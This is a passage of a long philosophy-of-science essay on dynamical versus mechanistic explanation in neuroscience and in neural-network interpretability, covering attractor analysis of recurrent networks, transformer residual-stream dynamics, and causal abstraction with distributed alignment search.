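Activation at each place x decays at a rate that depends on τ, while the input S drives it. The term g determines how strongly places excite or inhibit one another, and it changes as the infant matures. When activation at some place crosses a threshold, the infant reaches there. S is the sum of inputs from the layout of the task, the latest hiding and the memory of earlier reaches. An infant can therefore reach for the wrong place because the memory of reaching for A outweighs the sight of the toy at B. Zednik counts this as mechanistic because it breaks reaching down into simpler operations. But Thelen and colleagues only speculated about where in the brain such a field might be, so the model is at best a sketch of a mechanism.

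The other example is stronger, because the whole system is open to inspection. Randall Beer simulated an agent with a 14-neuron recurrent network for a brain. The agent moves left and right as an object falls towards it, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It scans each object from side to side before catching or avoiding it, though nobody designed it to. Beer divided the simulation's 16 equations into two coupled systems, the embodied brain and the environment. For every position of the object relative to the agent, he calculated the velocity the agent would settle into if its input stopped changing. He then plotted the agent's actual paths on a map of these velocities. The agent turns back when it stays long enough in a region where the mapped velocity points the other way, and overshoots when it crosses the region too quickly. Changing the size of these regions changes how often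 the agent catches or avoids objects.

Beer's analysis assigned roles to the brain and the environment, and then to individual neurons, even though the brain and the environment continuously influence each other. Some philosophers had thought that such mutual influence in nonlinear systems rules out assigning each part a role. Zednik acknowledges that it is uncertain how well the method would work for larger and more realistic systems.

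Zednik presents these models as mechanistic explanations rather than explanations by law. Gervais objects that a model can be both, since Thelen's equation still yields predictions from a general rule and the conditions of the task. Kaplan later also argued that dynamical and mechanistic explanation are compatible, because equations of this kind can reveal the timing of a mechanism's activities, but Kaplan thinks they explain only to the extent that they do this. Zednik's examples are compatible with that view, since they show that dynamical models can meet 3M but not that a model which fails it, like the finger model, explains anything.

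### Why do different neurons behave alike?

Ross defends explanations that fail 3M. In 1948 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin injected current into single crab neurons and sorted them by how they fired. Class I neurons begin firing at a very low rate, which rises smoothly as the current increases. Class II neurons start abruptly at a higher rate that then changes little, and class III neurons do not keep firing. Researchers have since found class I behaviour in crustacean motor neurons, the rat hippocampus and most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their molecular make-up. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of ion channel. This raises the question of why they all fire in the same way.

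Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the crucial part of an answer in 1986. Ross describes the reasoning in three steps:

1. Modellers start from detailed equations for a neuron and simplify them. Some variables change much faster than others, so they replace a fast variable with the value it quickly approaches. This leaves two variables, one for excitation and one for recovery.
2. In this form, every class I model goes from rest to steady firing through the same kind of bifurcation, known as a saddle-node on an invariant circle. A stable and an unstable fixed point on a loop meet and vanish, and the state then runs round the loop.
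3. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a continuous change of variables turns any model in a broad family with this bifurcation into a single "canonical" model:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

The angle θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, and r represents the input current. If r is negative, the equation has two fixed points and the neuron rests at the stable one. If r is positive, there are none, so θ keeps going round and the neuron fires once per lap. A lap takes π/√r units of time, so the firing rate is proportional to √r. The rate therefore rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin observed.

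In the canonical model, θ describes the behaviour of the whole neuron and r is an input from outside, so the model represents none of the neuron's parts. Ross concedes that the model alone might merely describe or predict. In Ross's view, it explains the firing only together with the reduction, which shows that the molecular differences do not affect this pattern of firing. Ross agrees with Kaplan and Craver that predictive success is not enough for explanation, but rejects their claim that a model must map onto a mechanism to explain.

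The argument depends on a distinction that Ross takes from the philosopher Robert Batterman between two questions. The first is why a particular rat neuron fires as it does, and the answer will probably describe its ion channels. The second is why neurons of rats, crabs and humans all fire in this way. Listing each cell's channels would not answer the second question, because the channels differ from cell to cell. Kaplan and Craver had dismissed such similarities as "merely suggestive", since finding the same pattern elsewhere does not explain why it occurs in a given neuron. That is correct, but it does not address why so many different neurons share the pattern.

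A mechanist could still object that the reduction starts from models of real ion channels, and that we would learn little about neurons from the theorem if those models were badly wrong. The theorem also assumes the shared bifurcation and doesn't explain why so many neurons have it. These points don't refute Ross, but they show that an explanation that doesn't mention parts may still depend on earlier research into parts.

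The finger model fits the movements of fingers, horses and pairs of people, but by the same reasoning, this wide fit itself needs explaining. To explain it as Ross explains class I firing, someone would have to show that models of these different systems all reduce to the same equation.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, rejects 3M as a general condition for a different reason. The argument concerns operations that recur in many parts of the nervous system, such as normalization, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. Different biological mechanisms can carry out this operation. On an efficient-coding explanation, normalization is useful because it lets neurons transmit information with little redundancy. This could help explain why many different circuits normalize, though how any one of them does so remains a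 question about its mechanism.

### Understanding without parts

Gervais returns to single systems and to the charge that a dynamical model without parts is a "mere description". He gives up the second premise of the dynamicist argument and agrees that a model does not explain just because it makes predictions, supports what-if claims or unifies many phenomena under one equation. But he keeps the conclusion that a model need not name parts, because he thinks such a model can provide understanding. He draws on de Regt, who links understanding to intelligible theories. The criterion from de Regt and Dennis Dieks also requires the theory to meet the usual logical, methodological and empirical requirements.

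His test case is a model by Henning Voss in which one system anticipates another:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y(t − τ))

The driver x evolves independently of y. The coupling, of strength k, pushes y until its value a time τ ago matches the present value of x. If the two systems have the same internal dynamics, y can then run ahead of x by exactly τ, although it contains no forecast of x. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey applied the model to daily rhythms in mammals, where processes such as body temperature and hormone production have to anticipate the cycle of light and dark. Gervais argues that the model lets us see, without calculation, why these rhythms adjust gradually after the cycle changes.

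Both sides agree that the Voss model fails 3M. David Kaplan and William Bechtel call it only a how-possibly model, because nobody has identified the parts of the mammalian system that would do the coupling. Gervais accepts this but thinks it has no bearing on whether the model provides understanding. That is hard to reconcile with his own criterion, which requires a theory to be intelligible and to meet empirical standards. If mammals' rhythms turn out to work differently, a biologist who grasps the Voss model still won't understand how those rhythms work. Gervais also allows that understanding may be necessary but not sufficient for explanation. If so, his argument shows only that such models are more than descriptions.

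The finger model is a better case for him because experiments have confirmed its main predictions. Someone who sees how the antiphase basin shrinks as the fingers move faster can predict that a faster rhythm will be easier to disrupt, and that slowing down will not restore the old pattern. This helps us understand how the fingers behave, but the model does not show what in the nervous system couples them.

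## Dynamical descriptions of trained networks

Researchers can test a dynamical description of a trained recurrent network more thoroughly than one of a pair of moving fingers, because they can read every weight, record every activation and start the network in any state. They can check whether an attractor arises from the network's internal workings and affects its output, or only summarizes its behaviour.

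### Fixed-point analysis

The usual way to look for attractors in a trained network comes from Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They wrote it for differential equations, but it is easier to follow for a network that updates in steps, h(t+1) = F(h(t), x):

1. Hold the input x constant, often at zero, so that the same rule applies at every step.
2. Define q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², which is half the squared distance that the state h would move in one step. At a fixed point q is zero. At a slow point, where the state barely moves, q is small.
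3. Take many starting states from those the network visits during its task, and from each one follow q downhill to a minimum.
4. Linearize the network around each point found. A small displacement δ from a fixed point changes by δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t), where J, the Jacobian, is the table of partial derivatives of F with respect to the units.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of J. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a mode, a pattern of activity across the units that one step simply multiplies by λ. The displacement shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

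A fixed point is an attractor if every mode shrinks, and a saddle if some modes shrink and others grow. The search in step 3 is valuable because it finds saddles as well as attractors. Running a network forward leads only to attractors, and running it backward leads only to points that repel in every direction.

The eigenvalues also determine how long the network retains a displacement. After t steps, a displacement along a mode with λ between 0 and 1 has shrunk to λᵗ of its original size. Setting λᵗ = e^(−t/τ) gives τ = −1/ln λ, the number of steps until about 37% is left. This is about 99 steps for λ = 0.99 and 9 for λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 the displacement never fades. A line attractor is a row of fixed points where the mode pointing along the row has λ close to 1 and the other modes fade much faster, so displacements along the row last much longer than displacements away from it.

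Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, so the network needed 2³ = 8 memories. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one per memory, and 16 were saddles with one growing mode. To see whether the network used a saddle to switch memories, they gradually raised the size of one input pulse from zero to full. The state passed closer to the saddle as the pulse grew, until a slightly larger pulse sent it to the new memory. The other two fixed points had four growing modes each and no obvious use, which suggests that a network can have fixed points that play no part in its task.

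### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this method on networks that label reviews positive or negative. They trained plain ("vanilla") recurrent networks and three gated types (LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks), which learn how much of the old state to keep at each step. The training data were the IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of network type and dataset, they analysed the networks that performed best on held-out data.

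Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden state, whereas an untrained network's states spread over many more. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that pointed in the direction from which the network reads its output. When the researchers started the network in a random state and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Since the average Yelp review has about 175 words, only a few modes could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

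The linear approximation also gives a formula for the effect of a single word. If word x comes k steps before the end of the review, it changes the final state by

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_in x)

where J_in x is the immediate push that the word gives to the state. The vector ℓₐ measures how much of that push goes into mode a, λₐᵏ is the fraction that survives to the end, and rₐ is the direction of the resulting change. For the slowest mode, λ is so close to 1 that a word counts almost equally wherever it appears. The researchers found that ℓ · J_in x had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones, and that r pointed along the line.

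This supplies what the word-score description lacked. The LSTM stores the running total as its position along the line, and each word adds a score of ℓ · J_in x to that total. These scores come from the network's own weights.

The linearized network approximates the original well for one step but badly over a whole review. Its one-step error was around 10% of the length of the state vector, but most words hardly change the state, so predicting no change at all might also give a small error by this measure. Over many steps the errors accumulated, the two networks' states diverged, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original. Linear models can do the task well, since one that the researchers trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. The linearized network therefore does badly because of its accumulated errors in approximating the LSTM,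 not because it is linear.

### What the line leaves out

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews, which would not affect a pure sum of word scores. Their best network, a GRU, lost about 4% in accuracy, which brought it close to a bag-of-words model. The network must therefore have used word order in a way that the line attractor doesn't describe.

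They found that words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line. J_in is different there, so the next word pushes the state differently. After "not", for example, "bad" moves the state towards the positive end. The state then returns to the line over 5 to 10 words. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variance in these deflections. The researchers had pictured the line using the two directions of greatest overall variance, and neither deflection direction showed up in those. They found the deflection directions only by searching for words that changed J_in.

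When they removed the part of the hidden state along these directions at every step, the network stopped taking context into account but continued to add up word scores. The network's initial state also lies off the line, in a position that gives extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing this displacement reduced the number of correct labels on the test set by 68, while removing a random pair of directions did not reduce it. They also raised a bag-of-words model's accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%, by adding decaying modifier effects and extra weight for opening and closing words.

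Two networks can share a line attractor and still respond differently to unfamiliar text, so knowing that a network has one is not enough to predict how it will respond to a phrase such as "not awful". Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an approximate line in all four designs, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. But shuffling the words reduced the accuracy of only the gated networks, and the vanilla network gave "awful" and "not awful" almost the same score.

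Neither study ran the obvious test of displacing the state along the line. If the state is pushed towards the positive end 100 words before a review finishes, and the slowest mode decays with a time constant of 1,000 words, about 90% of the push should remain at the end. The label should flip if that carries the state past the midpoint. An equally large push off the line should mostly fade. The Jacobian already predicts the effect of tiny pushes, and the runs without input showed that displaced states settle quickly. But the linearized network drifted away from the real one over a whole review, so its predictions about large pushes need checking.

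### Is the line attractor a mechanism?

The line attractor comes much closer than the finger model to meeting 3M, the requirement that a model map onto the mechanism. A position on the line is a property of the hidden state, through which the words affect the label. The dependencies in the model come from derivatives of the network's update rule. The line attractor therefore meets at least Kaplan's lenient version of 3M.

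The account is still incomplete as a mechanism because it doesn't explain how the LSTM's gates keep one mode's eigenvalue near 1. Each mode is also a pattern across all the units, so a mechanist who wants to locate each operation in a separate part can't do so here. That seems to be a property of the network rather than a fault in the description. Omitting negation is more serious because it leads to wrong predictions.

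### Shared topology, different geometry

Ross would ask why such different designs arrive at the same line, and answering that requires first knowing how far the similarity extends. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: the three-bit memory task, generating a sine wave at a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. They combined the same four designs with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

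They compared the networks' geometry by finding the linear transformation that best matched one network's activations to another's. By this measure, networks clustered by design and activation function. Some trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled trained networks with a different activation function, so similar geometry is poor evidence of similar function. To compare topology in the memory task, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points, with arrows showing where the state went when they started it near each point. These graphs were very similar across designs. In the sine-wave task, the state orbited a single fixed point for each requested frequency, and the linearized dynamics there rotated at roughly that frequency.

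The agreement had limits. The comparison worked only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the population and were the most likely to have a different topology. In the task with two noisy signals, all designs formed approximate line attractors, but the vanilla networks added up the signal with a single mode, while the gated networks used many modes.

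This evidence does not yet meet Ross's standard. Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem shows why the differences between neurons do not matter for how they start firing. The comparison of recurrent networks shows that the topology often varied little between designs, but it doesn't explain why.

In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) give a partial answer for a much simpler case, a linear network that receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay. If they penalize large weights, the best solution for all but short delays is a single persistent mode, much like a line attractor. If they penalize activity instead, the network does better by passing the pulse along a chain of directions and amplifying it on the way, so that it reaches the output at the right moment. They show that ordinary training from small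 initial weights leads to a solution like the single persistent mode. How often line attractors appear may therefore depend as much on how researchers train networks as on the tasks.

The chain-like networks also show a weakness in the common practice of starting an analysis by keeping only the few directions in which activity varies most, as in the sentiment study. In Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity networks, these were not the directions in which a small push during the delay had the greatest effect on the output. An analysis of only the high-variance directions could therefore describe the activity accurately but miss much of what caused the output.

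### Different dynamics for the same task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much less agreement between networks. They first trained a network with two neurons and only four weights to move its state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time, repeating the training from 10,000 random sets of initial weights. They found several kinds of solution, which all reached the target on time but behaved differently afterwards. Some networks settled at an attractor near the target, some circled near it indefinitely, and others passed through it and then decayed to zero.

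The researchers then trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must indicate which was larger. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse as a point where the network's state almost stopped changing, while others stored it as a repeating cycle. Both kinds performed well within the training range, but the output of a network that used cycles began to oscillate with larger pulses and longer delays.

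Another task was to reproduce the interval between a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse. In one network, "Ready" started a countdown to the response, and "Set" moved the network to a different point in the same countdown. When "Set" came later than it ever had in training, the network responded before "Set" arrived. Another network used separate paths for measuring the interval and reproducing it. It also had a limit cycle, which the researchers found only by testing longer intervals. The 400 networks fell into a few types, and the researchers could partly predict a network's type from its activity on familiar inputs.

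Turner and colleagues call their results "superficially opposite" to findings of shared topology, and suggest that the choice of tasks and the use of unexpected inputs explain the difference. Both explanations are plausible. The memory task fixes much of the topology, since eight memories that must last indefinitely need something like eight attractors. A task that ends after 50 steps constrains the topology less.

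Later work suggests that such variety is common. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the behaviour, dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. They describe how networks that perform similarly can solve a task in very different ways internally, which the field calls degeneracy. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same phenomenon in networks trained to switch rhythms, and concludes that researchers need many training runs to distinguish a robust mechanism from one that arose by chance in a single run.

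Researchers can also deliberately train networks to find different solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) did this by penalizing new networks for resembling the standard solution. The standard networks usually did better under familiar conditions, but one of the alternatives did moderately better on a memory task when the input was very noisy.

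An attractor found in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network trained on the same task has the same one. It is no worse an explanation of the first network, just as an account of a petrol engine is no less accurate because electric cars exist. But researchers have to examine each network, and test it outside its training range, before concluding that it has a familiar attractor.

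### Transformers, where time is depth

Each layer of a transformer updates a vector at each position, called the residual stream. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat this vector as a state that changes over time, with the layers as time steps. They recorded the vector at the last position of 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. They took two recordings per layer, so each passage gave a path of 64 points.

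The distance between successive points grew over the layers, most steeply in the last third of the model. They also plotted each of the 4,096 numbers against its own rate of change and counted an average of 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero after shuffling the order of the layers. They liken these paths to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls circles in such a plot, because the point moves right while the quantity is rising and left while it is falling. The rotations show that the numbers fluctuate in an orderly way, but they do not show that the model computes with orbits.

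Fernando and Guitchounts's perturbation experiment bears more directly on attractors. They "teleported" the state of one prompt to points on a grid in the two directions of greatest variance, then followed its path through later layers. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the original path, while those moved at layer 0 often ended up far away. They see this as evidence of self-correction. However, the teleported vector varied in only two of its 4,096 dimensions and took average values in the rest, and they acknowledge that such a drastic change may not show how the model responds to subtler ones. Returning to the same path in two dimensions also does not guarantee the same output.

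A deeper difficulty with calling these states attractors is that a transformer does not repeat a single rule. A recurrent network applies the same function F at every step, so we can ask where F would eventually take the state. In a transformer, leaving aside the other positions, the update is h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)), with different weights in each layer l, and the process stops after 32 layers. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network of this additive kind approximates an ordinary differential equation if every layer applies the same update. If the layers differ, the equation has to change over time.

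One layer's eigenvalues may be a poor guide to how a displacement changes over several layers. Suppose one layer turns a displacement (a, b) into (0, 2a), and the next turns (a, b) into (2b, 0). Each layer's eigenvalues are all zero, and applying either layer twice would erase any displacement. But if the two layers alternate, (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0), so this displacement quadruples every two layers. The formula τ = −1/ln λ works only when the same Jacobian applies at each step.

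Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, avoid this problem by reserving the word "dynamical" for networks that carry a state forward and use it later. They class ordinary layered networks as static, however deep they are. In their scheme a transformer is a sequence model because it works through the positions of a text, so its natural "time" is the order of the words. This is partly a matter of definition, and one can still describe a path through layers, but calling that path dynamical does not by itself mean that theorems about attractors apply to it.

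More recently, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) concludes that the motion from layer to layer does not fully determine what the model is computing. According to *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026), velocity and acceleration measure how much and how fast the vector changes, but not in which direction. It therefore fits a linear map to the layer-to-layer changes for each topic and examines the map's strongest modes. The map describes the changes in more detail, but it remains a phenomenal model until interventions show that its modes affect the output.

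### Training as a dynamical system

Dynamical systems theory applies more naturally to training, where the changing state is the full set of weights θ. Chemnitz and colleagues distinguish these dynamics *of* the network from the dynamics *on* the network, which carry data through it while the weights stay fixed. In its simplest form, training repeats one rule:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

L measures the network's error on the training data, ∇L is its slope, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. A minimum of L is a fixed point of this rule, so we can analyse its stability as before. In a direction where the error has curvature s, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηs. The displacement shrinks only if s is between 0 and 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, for instance, training will not settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 200. This helps explain why training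 reaches some of the many possible solutions and not others. In practice, however, each update usually uses a random sample of the data, which complicates the analysis.

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use the same framework to explain why training is hard to understand even for people who can observe every step. They attribute this "learning opacity" to three properties of training. Training is sensitive to the initial weights, so a small difference in them can change the outcome. It involves feedback, since each update depends on weights that earlier updates produced. It is also sensitive to the training data. They argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to eliminate.

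Turner and colleagues traced the final dynamics of their two-neuron networks back to the initial weights, but those networks had only four weights each. Even if we had a complete account of how training gave the film-review network its weights, we would still have to work out how those weights turn "superb" into a positive label, which is what the line attractor is used to explain.

Training can also make a simple system hard to follow. In *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, Munigety (2026) simulated 20 masses connected by springs and trained the mass values, damping and stiffness so that the system would recall an earlier input. Every variable has a plain physical meaning, and one can plot the positions, velocities and energy. But with damping below about 0.12, the network was chaotic. At the lowest damping tested, small differences grew at a rate of 0.23 per unit of time, or about tenfold every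 10 units. Munigety argues that one can easily see the path such a system takes, but not why a given input leads to a given output, any more than in other chaotic systems. The trained networks settled at damping values between 0.07 and 0.23, on both sides of the threshold, so the argument may not apply to all of them. Where it does, a reader with a correct description of every part and force, as 3M requires, will still have to run the simulation to find out what a new input does.

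## Algorithmic descriptions and causal abstraction

In one film-review network, the line attractor stores the running total of word scores. Any claim that a network carries out an algorithm needs a similar link between the algorithm and the network's internal states, because different algorithms can give the same outputs. For example, one sorting program repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while another finds the smallest item, then the next smallest, and puts each in its final place. Both return the same list, but if someone swaps the first two items halfway through, the first program will put them back in order and the second will leave them as they are.

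In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this idea to explain when a network implements an algorithm. It does so if interfering with the network has the same effects as interfering with the algorithm in the corresponding way. Earlier accounts required only that the system's states follow one another as the algorithm's do, and Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this was far too easy to satisfy.

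Comparing outputs alone can't show that a network implements an algorithm. LIME, a popular method, produces a phenomenal model by fitting a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, whatever their internal structure.

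### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. Most programs can be written this way, and so can a neural network, with its units as the variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the other variables in order. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and running the model again.

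In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on a "source" input, record the value of a chosen variable, and then run the model on a "base" input while holding the variable at the recorded value. Interpretability researchers call this patching. It avoids one danger of ablation, because the variable is set to a value that it takes on some actual input.

Suppose L is a network and H is an algorithm, both written as causal models. To compare them, we assign each variable of H its own group of units in L, with no unit in two groups, and a map from the values of those units to the values of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. Together, the maps turn a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm (call this τ) and an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm (call this ω). H is a constructive abstraction of L if

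τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Lᵢ is the network after the intervention. We can therefore intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and perform it on the algorithm, and get the same answer.

Like 3M, causal abstraction requires a model to map onto the mechanism. It is stricter than Kaplan's lenient version of 3M because every dependency in the algorithm has to hold under intervention.

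### Two pairs and three gates

Psychologists have long tested children and animals on a task called hierarchical equality. They show two pairs of objects and ask whether the objects in both pairs are related in the same way. Two squares match two smiling faces, because the objects within each pair are the same. A square and a star match a smile and a frown, because the objects within each pair differ. Two squares don't match a smile and a frown, because only the squares are the same.

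An obvious algorithm needs three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With inputs A₁ to A₄, the algorithm computes

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

and C = 1 means that the pairs match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small hand-built network for the same task. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The four units of the first layer are

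h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

The pairs match if y is 0. The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but this must be a slip. With a plus sign, two unequal pairs would give y = 1.98, which means "no match". The larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, on which this one is based, has a minus sign there.

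We align the two by mapping B₁ to the units h₁ and h₂. B₁ is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0. The second layer has no counterpart. We compare an ordinary run on the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) with an interchange intervention that takes h₁ and h₂ from the source input (1, 0, 0, 0).

| | First layer of the network | Network output | Algorithm |
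|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | (0, 0, 0, 1) | y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, no match | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, so C = 0 |
| After the interchange | (1, 0, 0, 1) | y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, match | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, so C = 1 |

Both rows have the same input, and its pairs do not match. But the interchange makes the network treat the first pair as unequal, and the output changes as the algorithm requires. The later layers depend on the first layer only through d₁ and d₂, so there are four cases to check. The output y is correct in all four, since it is 0 when d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0.01 when they differ. The three gates are therefore an exact abstraction of this network.

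Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit that computes the same outputs differently. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair is equal. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. A probe would find the same information in D₁ as in B₁. But D₁ has no effect on the output, so an interchange on D₁ that should flip the answer leaves it unchanged.

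### Rotating the axes

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its two hidden units hold the inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) after a rotation of 20°. The network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. For example, the units are about 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1), which add up to 1.88, and about −0.34 and 0.94 on (0, 1), which add up to 0.60.

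If the first unit stood for the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true". But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". If we rotate the axes back by 20°, the first coordinate equals the first input and the second coordinate equals the second. Copying the first coordinate from the run on (1, 1) and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is "true". The network therefore contains both variables, but each lies along a direction that combines the two units.

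A translation, such as this rotation, is a one-to-one redescription of a system's states, so it loses no information. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, a relation they call abstraction under translation. The definition depends on which translations are permitted. These might include only rotations or every one-to-one function.

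If we allow complicated translations, even the circuit with the idle D₁ implements the three gates. We can let B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be XNOR(D₁, D₂), which loses no information. But to set B₁ to 0, a researcher would have to hold D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that ignores the first pair and outputs 1 when the second pair differs, which amounts to rebuilding the circuit. A recent theorem implies that if we allow any translation, then under mild conditions every network implements every algorithm that solves its task.

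Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept the permissive definition. They think we are reluctant to apply it to such a circuit because of our standards for a good explanation, and that a claim of implementation can be true but explain little. They argue that we nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases we have not observed. A child who compares shapes and faces by the three-gate method should also manage shapes and arrows, if the child can tell whether two arrows point the same way. A contrived translation that works for shapes and faces gives us little reason to expect the same success with arrows.

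### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix R.
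3. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Perform the corresponding interchange on the algorithm, and adjust R to make the network's output more like the algorithm's.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, changing only R and never the network's weights.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 1 means the outputs matched on every interchange tested. On a task with two balanced answers, chance is about 0.5.

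The researchers trained a small three-layer network on hierarchical equality, using random vectors as objects. It was perfectly accurate, even on new objects. They then searched its first layer for the two variables B₁ and B₂. When they matched the variables to groups of neighbouring neurons, the best score was 0.60. With a learned rotation, the score reached 1.00. When they replaced the learned rotation with the closest assignment of variables to separate neurons, the score fell to 0.73.

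These scores are the best of three runs, and the researchers computed them on the same data they used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. But the search could not make just any algorithm fit. An alternative that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end also solves the task, but it scored about 0.5 in the first layer. The researchers also could not split the direction for "the first pair is equal" into parts that identified the objects, so the network seems to have computed whether the pair was equal rather than just storing the objects' identities.

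In another test, they searched for rotations in untrained networks that performed at chance on the task. No rotation raised the score in small networks, but some did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score is therefore less convincing in a very wide layer, because the search has more random structure to exploit.

A perfect score can also be misleading about what a variable represents. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and "not" reverses the direction of such inferences. One proposed algorithm has a variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. It scored 1.00 in the ninth layer, but the researchers could split the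 supposed entailment variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. Moving both words from one run to another also moves the relation between them, so the network would pass the test even if it had not yet computed that relation. The algorithm's variables predicted these interchanges correctly, but it misplaced the step that computes entailment.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model, by also learning how many dimensions each variable needs. In one task, Alpaca judged whether a price lies between two numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite later work in which such variables, found with linear translations, helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Predicting behavior on new variants is better evidence of explanation than a high score on familiar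 prompts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

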